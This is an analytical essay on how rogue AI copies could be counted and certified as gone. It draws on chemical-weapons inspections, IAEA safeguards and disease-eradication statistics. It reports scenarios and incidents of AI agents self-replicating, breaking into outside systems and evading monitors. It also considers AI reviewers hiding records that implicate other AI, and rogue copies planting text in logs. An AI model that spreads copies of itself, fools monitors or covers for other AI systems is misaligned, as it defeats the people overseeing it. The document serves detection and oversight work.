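In August 2013, a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Syria then joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons and submitted a declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty. The declaration listed 46 facilities at 26 locations (OPCW, 2025). Other countries took the declared chemicals out of Syria in 2014 and destroyed them. Froggyweb's *Chemical weapons agency chief says Damascus meetings first step towards improved ties* (2025) puts the total destroyed at 1,300 metric tons.

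This verified that the declaration was correct but not that it was complete. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) recounts that Bashar al-Assad's government used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and that chlorine gas was used in Douma in 2018. The OPCW had meanwhile identified 26 issues with the declaration. Its report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) states that only seven had been resolved by May 2026 and that the declaration still could not be considered "accurate and complete".

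Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. The OPCW received information suggesting that more than 100 further locations might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 of them and judged that Syria should perhaps have declared at least four. If the other locations were similar, this would be true of about a fifth of the total. But inspectors visited high-priority locations first, so the true share may be lower.

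That month, a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) puts the number of munitions at more than 70 and says that searchers also found ingredients for sarin. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that a British diplomat told the Security Council the discovery disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014. The discovery shows that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but some of the munitions could have been left over from before 2014. The sarin attack after that date is better evidence of an active programme.

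In June, Syria added a production facility, a nerve-agent ingredient and empty munitions to its declaration (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons*, 2026). In early November, a team identified what seemed to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

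Syria's search is still incomplete even though the government is cooperating. The government had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents by October (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*), but the new officials did not run the old programme and have to work out for themselves what it did. Israel bombed known weapons sites after Assad fell, which may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared gas cylinders disappeared from a site Syria had already reported to the OPCW. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the organisation, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration" to be possible.

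Before 2024, the evidence on Syria looked much like the evidence on Iraq in 2003. In both countries, a dictator had obstructed inspectors, used chemical weapons and left a long list of unexplained gaps. But Iraq had no stockpile, while Syria had undeclared munitions and was still using chemical weapons. Nobody could have distinguished the two cases using the lists of gaps alone, but the sarin victims in 2017 were direct evidence that Syria still had weapons.

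### What a population of AI copies could supply

South Africa had the relevant records, a cooperative government that others had good reason to believe, and a test it could pass. All three would be difficult to obtain from a population of AI copies.

Records would be the biggest technical problem. A material balance works for uranium because the amount of feed uranium limits how much product can be made. Copying a file of weights uses up no raw material, so the number of copies has no such limit. A developer's logs might show that exactly one set of weights left its computers, but by the next day there could be ten copies or ten thousand, and deleting thousands of them would not show whether any were left.

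Running copies use computing time, which cloud companies can measure. A company could compare the time its GPUs were in use with the time customers paid for, and investigate any difference. This might reveal copies running on hijacked machines. It would miss copies on servers rented with stolen money, because that time would have been paid for, and it would miss every stored copy that was not running.

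Defenders can at least avoid repeating Iraq's mistake of 1991. A company that finds a rogue copy and quietly wipes the machine also destroys the evidence that the copy existed. Investigators who later learn that the machine was infected will have another gap to explain. Recording a fingerprint of the weights and the time of deletion, and having an independent witness present, would take little extra work.

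Cooperation would be harder to get from rogue AI than from a country, because the copies have no government that could open every site and order its staff to talk. A captured copy could answer questions, but it might not know where the others were. Some populations might keep a shared list of members, perhaps on a message board, and investigators who obtained it would have something like the documents from Kamel's farm. They would still need to check the list against records that the copies could not alter. The developer could cooperate fully about its own computers, but it would know little about copies elsewhere.

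Rogue copies would also often lack the motive that made South Africa believable. A copy trying to keep running would have good reason to avoid being counted. One carrying out a badly written instruction might not try to hide, but it would have no particular reason to help either. Investigators may not be able to tell these cases apart, and if they assume that copies are good at hiding, searches that find nothing will barely change their minds, as happened with Iraq.

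A standard fixed beforehand is the only thing people could supply without help from the copies. It would need to specify which gaps investigators must close and what they should conclude about any that nobody can close. Otherwise, people could loosen the standard as easily as tighten it. In 2021, member states of the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights until it had completed a list of measures, including resolving every open issue with its declaration. In November 2025 they allowed the organisation's Executive Council to consider progress instead, and the Council restored the rights in July 2026 with issues still unresolved. Restoring them may have been a sensible reward for cooperation, but it did not certify that the weapons were gone.

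## What evidence could support declaring rogue AI gone

A standard set in advance should start with the wording of the declaration. Nobody could establish that "no rogue AI exists", though the claim is easy to understand. A more careful declaration might say, "On 1 December 2027, fewer than 100 instances of model X, or of models derived from it, were running outside the developer's control (95% confidence)."

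Vets have to word similar claims about animal diseases. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (2024) that proving a population free of an infection with certainty would mean testing every animal with a perfectly accurate test. Instead, vets choose a low level of infection, called the design prevalence, and calculate the probability that their search would have found a case if the infection were at least that common. The figure of 100 instances in the declaration about model X corresponds to the design prevalence.

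The 95% means that if 100 or more instances had existed, the search would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. The probability that fewer than 100 exist is a different quantity, which would again depend on a prior. The right standard is also not always 95%. Meletis and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to choose the search that minimizes the cost of searching plus the expected cost of wrongly declaring an infection gone. This would justify a longer search for a model that can break into power stations than for one that can only send spam.

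The declaration about model X covers only running instances, so a stored copy of the weights would not make it false. Vets have to make a similar choice when they define a herd infected with bovine viral diarrhoea. Calves that catch the disease before birth can become major sources of infection, but no current test can detect them in the womb, so the definition may include or exclude them. Either choice is legitimate if the declaration states it clearly.

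In 2013 the EU stopped recognising countries as "free" of classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, and began recognising them as having a "negligible risk" of it. It made the change because the disease has a long incubation period and vets cannot test for it in live animals, according to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia to be recognised as having a negligible risk of classical scrapie*. The EU also aligned its criteria with those that the World Organisation for Animal Health uses for a "scrapie-free" country, so much the same evidence can now support either phrase.

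### How long the search has to find nothing

Let q be the chance that searchers notice a given running copy on a given day, and call one copy running for one day a copy-day. If detections are independent, the chance of noticing nothing in D copy-days is (1 − q)^D. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three again:

D ≈ 3/q

If q is one in a million, a search needs about three million copy-days to reach 95% sensitivity. The table shows how long different populations would take to reach that total, both with this search and with one ten times better. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured q for rogue AI.

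| Population | Wait if q is 1 in a million | Wait if q is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy at first, doubling every four days | 76 days | 63 days |
| The same, but growth stops at 1,000 copies | 8 years | 11 months |
| One copy at first, gaining one every four days | 13 years | 4 years |
| A constant 100 copies | 82 years | 8 years |
| One copy that runs but never spreads | 8,200 years | 820 years |
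| A stored copy that never runs | Forever | Forever |

Even a very poor search would eventually detect a fast-growing population, but probably too late to stop it from spreading widely. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a population on household devices doubles in a matter of days. If it doubles every four days, half of all its copy-days so far fall in the last four days. A search that has found nothing for two months may therefore be nearly certain to find something in the third, but by day 76 there would be about 520,000 copies.

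If the copies deliberately stopped spreading at 100, searchers would need to wait 82 years instead of 76 days, even though each copy would be just as easy to notice as before. A shortage of suitable machines could also stop growth early, so searchers should rely on a short wait from the first row of the table only if they have good reason to think growth would continue.

A small population might do less harm, but it could start growing again after the declaration. Searchers would have a much better chance of finding it once it grew, so they should keep searching.

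The date in the declaration matters because even a year without a detection is weak evidence about a recent escape. Suppose a copy escaped 60 days before the declaration and the number of copies doubled every four days, reaching about 33,000. If q, the daily chance of detecting each copy, were one in a million, there would still be an 83% chance that nobody had detected any of them. If the number of copies had instead been constant all year, a year without a detection would rule out more than about 8,200 copies at 95% confidence. Ruling out more than 100 in the same time would require a q of about one in 12,000.

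### Combining several detectors

No single detector could cover cloud servers, office networks and household devices. Vets have a standard method for combining evidence from different kinds of search, scenario-tree analysis, which Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007) set out in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*. The tree starts by assuming that the infection is present at the design prevalence. Its branches divide the population into groups with different risks, then divide each group by whether an animal is infected and whether the test would detect it. If a share d of the animals in a group is infected and the test detects a share s of those, the chance that testing n animals finds at least one case is:

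1 − (1 − d × s)^n

To combine the groups, the analyst multiplies their chances of finding nothing. The table applies this to 100 running copies of an AI model, using made-up numbers for a three-month search.

| Where the copies are | Copies | Chance of finding each | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers at cloud companies | 60 | 3% | 16% |
| GPU servers elsewhere | 30 | 1% | 74% |
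| Household devices | 10 | 0.1% | 99% |

0.16 × 0.74 × 0.99 ≈ 0.12

The combined search has an 88% chance of finding at least one copy, but that chance would fall below 10% if all 100 copies were on household devices. An analyst therefore has to justify the assumption about where the copies would be as well as the estimate of how good each detector is.

Simple multiplication also assumes that the detectors fail independently. Martin, Cameron and Greiner include ways to adjust for links between detectors, but the analyst can adjust only for links they know about.

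Sweden provides a real test of the method. In *Combining information from surveys of several species* (2011), Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues used scenario trees to judge whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a fox tapeworm that can kill people. They combined ten years of tests on foxes, raccoon dogs, pigs, wild boar and small rodents, none of which had found the parasite. Starting from even odds, they calculated a 99% probability that Sweden was free of it at the end of 2009.

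The paper appeared on 11 February 2011, and the parasite was first found in Sweden that same month (Isaksson, Hagström and colleagues, 2014, *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*). Tests on 2,985 more foxes showed that it was established in three regions and that about 0.1% of foxes carried it.

Wahlström and colleagues had assumed that if the parasite was present, at least 1% of foxes would have it. Sweden tested 305 foxes in 2009. If the test detected 84% of infected foxes, the value they considered most likely, the chance of finding at least one was:

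1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.84)^305 ≈ 0.92

With 0.1% of foxes infected, the same calculation gives only 23%. The 99% was a reasonable answer to whether the parasite had reached 1% of foxes, but not to whether it was in Sweden at all. Wahlström and colleagues reported that lowering the figure for foxes to 0.05% reduced Sweden's probability of freedom to 54%, and they mentioned that the parasite might already be present below the design prevalence. A headline that Sweden was 99% likely to be free of the parasite would have omitted these caveats, so a declaration about rogue AI should put its figure of 100 instances in the main sentence.

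Finland's result stayed at 98% when Wahlström and colleagues lowered the figure for foxes, because experienced biologists had also dissected thousands of voles there. The vole dissections were a different kind of search, so the conclusion depended less on one assumption.

Searching in the right places also helps. *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* reports that tests of 3,266 foxes between 2000 and 2010 found a parasite in only one. Researchers later collected fox droppings near sites where they were also trapping rodents, and found the parasite in all four study regions, including two where nobody had known whether it was present. For rogue AI, searching GPU servers first would probably be more productive than sampling machines at random.

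Scenario trees also allow for new arrivals. Suppose a search leaves a 1% probability that rogue copies of a model exist, and there is a 10% chance of a new escape over the following year. The probability at the end of that year, before any new searching, is:

0.01 + 0.10 − 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.11

Most of the reassurance from declaring rogue AI gone is lost within a year. The chance of a new escape might be very low for a closed model that its developer has deleted or secured well. If anyone can download the weights, the chance would be much higher, and even a well-supported declaration would soon be out of date.

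### Measuring detectors with decoys

The planted test copies described earlier are the most direct way to measure q. They could be harmless decoys that fill as much memory as a model, load the GPU in the same way and send similar traffic, but can't copy themselves or attack anything. Testers would put them only on machines whose owners had agreed.

Suppose testers run 1,000 decoys for 90 days, which makes 90,000 decoy-days, and searchers find nine. The estimated daily chance of detecting a copy, q, is then one in 10,000, and searchers would need about 300 days for a 95% chance of finding at least one copy in a population of 100 similar ones. But nine detections could easily be a lucky result, so a cautious declaration would use the lower 95% limit for q, about one in 19,000, which raises the wait to 19 months.

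Decoys are of little use for measuring a very poor detector. If q were one in a million, the same test would find nothing about 91% of the time. Testers would need about 27,000 decoys for a year to expect even ten detections. Spending the money on a better detector would be more useful.

Isaksson and colleagues calibrated a DNA test for the fox tapeworm in a similar way. They added between one and 13 tapeworm eggs to each sample of tapeworm-free fox droppings. The test found tapeworm in all 11 samples with five eggs and three of the four with one egg, but missed it in one of the six with six eggs. They estimated that a sample needs about five eggs for a 95% chance of detection.

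They also tried the test on droppings from 93 Swiss foxes known to be infected, and it detected 82. It detected 44 of the 46 foxes with more than 100 worms, and the two it missed had only immature worms. The trial with planted eggs could not have revealed this weakness, because those eggs all came from a mature worm.

Searchers could do the same with rogue AI. They could plant decoys with different levels of activity to find out how active a copy must be for a detector to notice it. If a real outbreak ever happened, they could take the copies found by other methods and check how many the detector had also noticed.

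### When every detector has the same blind spot

Suppose there is a 10% chance that every detector would miss the population completely, perhaps because its traffic looks exactly like that of a popular app. The search's sensitivity could then never exceed 90%, however long it ran, so declaring the population gone at 95% confidence would be impossible even after the 82 years in the table.

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a search with a sensitivity of 0.9 lowered someone's estimate of the chance of presence from 50% to 9%. With this blind spot, that person can't get below 9%, however long they search. Similarly, waiting longer than polio's three years would have done little to reveal the virus in parts of Borno where nobody could look for it.

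A different kind of detector could reduce the remaining doubt. If it had a 50% chance of working where all the others failed, the blind spot would shrink from 10% to 5%, and the chance that rogue AI was still present would eventually fall to just under 5%. A detector that found only copies the others could already find would shorten the wait but leave that chance at 9%. Vets face a similar problem with cattle that are persistently infected with bovine viral diarrhoea, which shed large amounts of virus but produce no antibodies. Vets could repeat antibody tests for years without finding these animals, whereas a single test for the virus might find them.

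The 10% is the hardest figure in the case to support, because decoys can reveal a particular weakness but can't measure the chance of one that nobody has thought of. Experts would have to estimate that chance and explain their reasons. They should also publish how the result changes with different estimates, as Wahlström and colleagues did for the share of infected foxes.

### Could rogue copies stay hidden?

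Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about how hard it would be to find and remove rogue AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, who works at the American research organisation RAND, examined what the United States could do about a dangerous AI system that had spread around the world. The scenarios he cites include METR's "Rogue Replication Threat Model" (2024), by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, in which AI uses the internet to copy itself and coordinate the copies.

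Vermeer considered three extreme measures and found none reliable. One was to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse might take about 150 detonations, and ordinary buildings could still shield many of the computers inside. Another was to shut down the internet, which would be very hard to do completely and would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. A shutdown would also stop most of the traffic that network telescopes and sinkholes record, so finding no copies during one would be very weak evidence that they were gone.

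The third measure was to release AI tools that spread from machine to machine. Some would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and others would search for it and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are relatively more likely to work than the other measures, but calls them highly speculative. If a deletion tool could read the files on every machine it reached, it might find stored weights, which no search of network traffic can find. But people might lose control of a tool that spreads itself, and investigators might then have to certify that it was gone too.

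These conclusions apply to an extreme case. Vermeer assumed that the AI was already widespread, or soon would be, and posed a catastrophic threat. He also left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. His analysis is good evidence that such a population would be hard to remove once established, but it doesn't show that a smaller or less capable one would survive.

METR's assessment from May 2026 is more reassuring, though it covers a narrower question. With access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR looked at whether agents could run inside those companies without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority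 effort to shut it down.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains why staying hidden was harder than starting. An agent would have to avoid suspicion in cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring at the same time, and one inconsistency could expose it. The models often made obvious mistakes. METR's researcher at Anthropic gave the company's best internal models a mix of good and bad strategies for avoiding its monitors, and the models were barely better than chance at telling the good from the bad.

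The monitors were not very strong either. METR reports that the researcher, playing a rogue model, disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes, and today's models generally have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. He estimated that a model taking enough actions to achieve anything meaningful would be caught within days, or at most weeks.

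Suppose that means a 10% chance of detection each day, which is 100,000 times the value of q behind the 82-year wait. A single agent would then have only about a 5% chance of avoiding detection for a month. The two assessments are compatible because a company can search its own logs and knows who is supposed to be using its machines, while nobody has the same access to every computer in the world. It would therefore be far easier to certify that rogue AI was gone from a company than from the internet.

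METR warned in May that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Investigators found the agents once they searched the transcripts properly, which fits METR's conclusion about active investigations. But OpenAI's staff had noticed earlier signs without stopping the activity, so METR's finding is reassuring only if someone starts an investigation.

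Models from other developers also reached outside systems that summer. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) mentions that a Meta model broke into a third-party service after the company accidentally gave it internet access. These incidents make it harder to assume that rogue activity would stay on a developer's own machines, where METR's finding applies. They don't provide a value for q on the open internet, because none is known to have left a self-sustaining population to search for.

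METR planned to repeat its assessment later in 2026. Models have improved since the spring, so anyone using the May result to declare rogue AI gone would need new tests with agents at least as capable as the rogue ones.

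## Who could make the declaration credible

A developer could supply all the evidence described so far and still convince few people, because it would be clearing its own model. An independent body would have to judge the evidence. Before it started, its founders would need to decide who appoints the members, who pays them, what they can inspect, and what standard they will apply. The founders would also need to decide whether a member who disagrees can say so in public, and what would make the body withdraw its declaration.

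### The IAEA's yearly conclusion

The IAEA, whose inspectors also worked in Iraq and South Africa, publishes findings every year about the countries it inspects. Its strongest finding, called the "broader conclusion", is that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

The IAEA normally draws this conclusion only for a country that has two agreements with it. The first is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the country declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to sign one. Iraq had one before 1991 and ran a secret weapons programme anyway. Largely because of that failure, governments agreed in 1997 on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary second agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places.

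The inspectors must then find no sign that the country has diverted declared material from peaceful use and, in the wording of an IAEA (2025) report on Iran, "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities". In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries, of which 137 had both agreements in force. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For 61 others, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful use. In 2025, 75 countries had the broader conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

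The conclusions the IAEA can draw depend on its access. Some countries with very little nuclear material still have an old protocol that, as the IAEA explains, suspends the agency's right to carry out checks there. Few of these countries are likely to be hiding anything, but the European Union notes that the IAEA cannot draw any conclusion about them.

Each finding covers one year, so the IAEA can decline to repeat it without accusing anyone. For 2025 it again could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from checking some declared material, though they found nothing that raised a proliferation concern. After military attacks in Iran, the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from the country by the end of June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). It drew no conclusion for that year about material at several Iranian sites.

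A similar finding for AI might be that inspectors saw no indication of unauthorised copies of model X on a cloud company's machines during 2027. If the company refused access in 2028, the finding would lapse without anyone having to prove that the company was hiding something.

### The rinderpest declaration of 2011

Rinderpest was a virus that killed cattle, buffalo and related wild animals, often causing famine. In 2011 it became the second disease to be eradicated, after smallpox. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (then the OIE) both declared the world free of it.

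Certification that rinderpest was gone began with individual countries. In 2000 the OIE accepted 86 countries as historically free of the disease (Joint FAO/OIE Committee, 2011). Others had to submit a dossier of evidence. A group of rinderpest experts assessed it, a scientific commission reviewed their advice, and delegates from the OIE's member countries made the decision. In 2008 the OIE let more countries in low-risk regions qualify as historically free, which sped up certification considerably. By January 2011 the process had covered all 198 countries and territories with susceptible animals.

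In 2009 FAO and the OIE created a joint committee, modelled on smallpox's Global Commission, to judge whether these results showed that the virus was gone worldwide. Each organisation nominated three members, and the chairman was independent. The committee met four times and mostly reviewed other people's work, although two members went to Addis Ababa on a mission about the Somali region.

The committee was not entirely independent. The organisations that nominated six of its members had worked on the eradication campaign and had a target date of 2010. They asked the committee both to judge the evidence for the declaration and to draft it. Much of that evidence came from governments, and OIE (2021) disclaims responsibility for errors in what national veterinary services declare.

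The risk of a mistake was probably small, because the last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001 and a virus this deadly to cattle would have been hard to overlook for ten years. Rogue AI could be much easier to overlook, so a certifier that received similar dossiers from cloud companies would need to repeat some of the companies' searches itself.

The committee concluded that rinderpest "as a freely circulating viral disease has been eliminated from the world". It added that stored virus remained a threat, because laboratories in more than 20 countries still held some, under varying levels of security. Under its guidelines, countries were to destroy the virus or keep it in approved, regularly inspected facilities, and FAO and the OIE were to maintain a worldwide inventory. The same rules applied to full-length copies of the virus's genetic material, since a laboratory might use one to recreate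 the virus. A file of model weights needs even stricter control, because anyone with a suitable computer can run it.

FAO and the OIE have agreed in advance how they would withdraw the declaration. Under the plan by Myers, Metwally and colleagues (2018), a case counts once a designated laboratory confirms it. The country then loses its disease-free status, and the heads of both organisations announce that the world's disease-free status is suspended. How soon the country can apply to regain its status depends on how it ends the outbreak.

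| What the country does | Wait before applying |
|---|---|
| Slaughters infected animals | 3 months after the last slaughter |
| Also vaccinates others, then slaughters those too | 3 months after the last slaughter |
| Slaughters infected animals, vaccinates others and keeps them | 6 months after vaccination stops |
| Only vaccinates | 24 months after vaccination stops |

The last wait is probably so long because infected animals stay alive and the vaccine produces antibodies that make hidden infections harder to recognise. In every case, the country has to submit a new dossier and international experts have to visit.

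Unlike the IAEA's conclusion, the rinderpest declaration does not expire. According to the OIE's *Official Disease Status*, countries no longer have to reconfirm every year that they are free of the disease. A permanent declaration makes sense for a virus whose remaining stocks are in known laboratories, but less sense for AI models that could escape again.

### What exists for AI

No organisation has the job of certifying that rogue AI is gone. Several organisations have some of the necessary skills or access, but none can make cloud companies, chip owners and network operators in different countries open their records.

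National AI security institutes probably have the most suitable staff. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' cooperation, but it has no general power to search other companies' computers, let alone those abroad. It might also have a conflict of interest, since Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during one of the institute's tests. If a model escaped from such a test, somebody else should certify the clean-up.

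The US government set up a system in June 2026 to vet advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. By August, officials had finished the framework for these reviews, but the White House would not comment on whether it would publish it, according to Semafor. In September, advocates were still asking for its release in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A secret standard may be useful for testing models, but the public could not check a declaration against it.

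OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood read its agents' transcripts, but the company invited them and initially chose what they saw. They had no right to follow an agent onto another company's servers.

The White House accord of September 2026 should bring in more outsiders. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

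- internal controls on the models
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an external auditor who assesses whether they work
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. President Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms for the companies partly as "police yourselves".

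These auditors might still establish whether a model's weights had left a developer's computers and whether the developer's monitoring would have detected this. But each company chooses its own auditor, whose job is to assess that company's controls. Two of the largest cloud companies, Amazon and Microsoft, are not among the signatories. Nearly all the edits that OpenAI's agents made to the German wiki came from Microsoft's cloud, so an auditor with access only to the six signatories could not have traced them from within that cloud.

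State laws can at least compel developers to report incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) explains that from January 2027 New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California already requires reports within 15 days. A certifier could learn from these reports that a search was necessary. But the laws cover developers, so they would not help the certifier search machines belonging to a foreign cloud company or the owner of an infected TV box.

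Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November, promising shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The agreement could help information cross borders, but can't compel anyone to provide it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

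On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A shared method would help a certifier, but so far Guterres has only asked for one.

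Courts can order a cloud company to hand over records, but usually only for a particular case and within their own country. In principle, the UN Security Council could order every country to admit inspectors, as it ordered Iraq to do in 1991. The United States or China could veto such an order, and both have large AI industries that they might not want foreigners to inspect.

### Deciding whose AI it is

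A declaration about model X also requires investigators to work out which incidents involved model X. An attack might instead come from another model, from criminals using a copy they control, or from a government that wants people to blame rogue AI.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, with about 50 participants in total. The participants played senior US officials responding to a cyberattack that had taken over vehicles, robots and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first round, nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

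The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on the culprit. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. A few measures made sense in either case, including better defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

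They also recognised that the government could see little by itself and would need information from whoever owned or operated the affected networks. A certifier would also depend on those owners and operators for information.

The exercise is good evidence that attribution would matter, but it did not test whether attribution was possible, because the organisers told participants the answer in the second round. Outside the exercise, it took four months for anyone to publicly link the RubyGems attack to AI agents. Governments would also have reasons to dispute an attribution that suited a rival. A certifier with members from several countries, including rivals, would therefore be more convincing than a national agency, though probably slower.

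### Who gains from declaring too early or too late

Suppose another year of searching would cost K and, if rogue copies remain, would prevent a loss of L. If p is the probability that they remain, it makes sense to stop searching and declare them gone when:

p < K/L

People who have different amounts to lose will want to declare at different times, even if they agree completely about the evidence. The figures in this table are made up.

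| Who decides | Cost of another year (K) | Loss if copies remain (L) | Declares when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| The developer | $3 billion in lost sales | $10 billion in damages | 30% |
| A company that sells searches | None, because it earns money | Any | Never |

The developer would declare too early because other people would bear most of the damage. Its investors would have a similar incentive, since a declaration would probably raise the share price. A government might want good news before an election, hope to protect an important industry, or have close ties to the companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors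 in 2025 to a political committee aligned with him. Critics would cite these donations if the board cleared a donor's model, though the donations don't show that the board would be biased.

Security companies and government agencies whose budgets depend on the threat would have an incentive to delay the declaration. They could nearly always justify another year of searching, since no search can prove that nothing is left. Even honest officials might hesitate, because the public would blame them for a false declaration but would hardly notice an unnecessary year of searching.

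Public funding that continues after the declaration would reduce this second bias, because staff are less likely to resist a declaration that does not end their jobs. Someone also has to keep monitoring after the declaration. The rinderpest committee recommended that FAO and the OIE keep a specialist secretariat with adequate resources.

### Using AI to search for AI

Searchers would almost certainly need AI to read the evidence, because people could not read hundreds of millions of transcripts. A sceptic could object that the AI reading the records might protect the AI it was looking for, especially if both used the same model. This objection applies to the year's investigations, in which GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts of agents it had powered and Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude models.

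The objection matters much more for a declaration of absence than for a report that rogue AI exists. A person can check any record that an AI reader flags as suspicious, but probably nobody will look again at the records it dismisses. A declaration of absence depends on those dismissed records.

Spot checks by people would catch a careless reader but not one that hid a few important records. Suppose a reader dismisses a million records, including ten that it should have flagged, and people reread 300 of them at random. The chance that they see any of the ten is:

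300 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.3%

A better safeguard is to have models from different developers read everything separately, and to have people check whatever any of them flags. Testers could also mix in disguised records from known rogue agents to see whether each model catches them. The models should run on isolated machines and be unable to change the records. A rogue copy could still mislead them by planting text in a log, so the tests should include such text too.

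These precautions only partly answer the objection, because models from different developers could share a weakness. Some of the evidence should therefore come from methods that don't use AI, such as physically inspecting servers or comparing GPU use with customers' bills.

### A proposed certifying body

The design below is a proposal. It combines parts of the nuclear and rinderpest models, and no such body exists.

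| Question | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | Several governments and scientific academies each nominate some, and no member may have a financial interest in a developer, cloud company or security company |
| Who pays? | Large developers and cloud companies pay a levy, which stays the same for five years whatever the body finds |
| What can it inspect? | Cloud companies and network operators agree beforehand to run standard searches and let inspectors repeat a random sample |
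| What standard applies? | The body publishes the model, number of instances, confidence level and tests before the search, and any later change applies only to the next search |
| Who may dissent? | Any member may publish a dissent alongside the declaration, with their own estimate of the probability that copies remain |
| How does a declaration end? | It expires after a year, and a confirmed sighting suspends it immediately |

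Fixed funding deals with only some of the incentives. Members might still hope for jobs in the industry, so they should wait a few years before taking one. The body could also give outsiders a reason to prove it wrong by paying a reward for the first confirmed sighting, as WHO did for smallpox.

It may seem harsh to suspend a declaration of "fewer than 100 instances" after a single sighting. But a search with 95% sensitivity should detect about three copies on average if 100 are running. Suppose it detected none, and investigators later realise that one incident during the search had involved model X. By the standard statistical tables, a single detection is compatible at 95% confidence with an average of up to 4.74, so the upper limit on the number of copies rises to:

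100 × 4.74 / 3.00 ≈ 158

If a copy of model X were sighted after the declaration date, the declaration would no longer meet its own standard. To restore it, searchers would need to do about 58% more searching in total without finding another copy. The sighting would not make the original statement false, but it would be a good reason to stop relying on the declaration until investigators knew whether the copy was a survivor or a new escape. Two laboratories should confirm any sighting before the declaration is suspended, in case it is a false alarm or a hoax. A sighting of a different model would not affect the declaration about model X.

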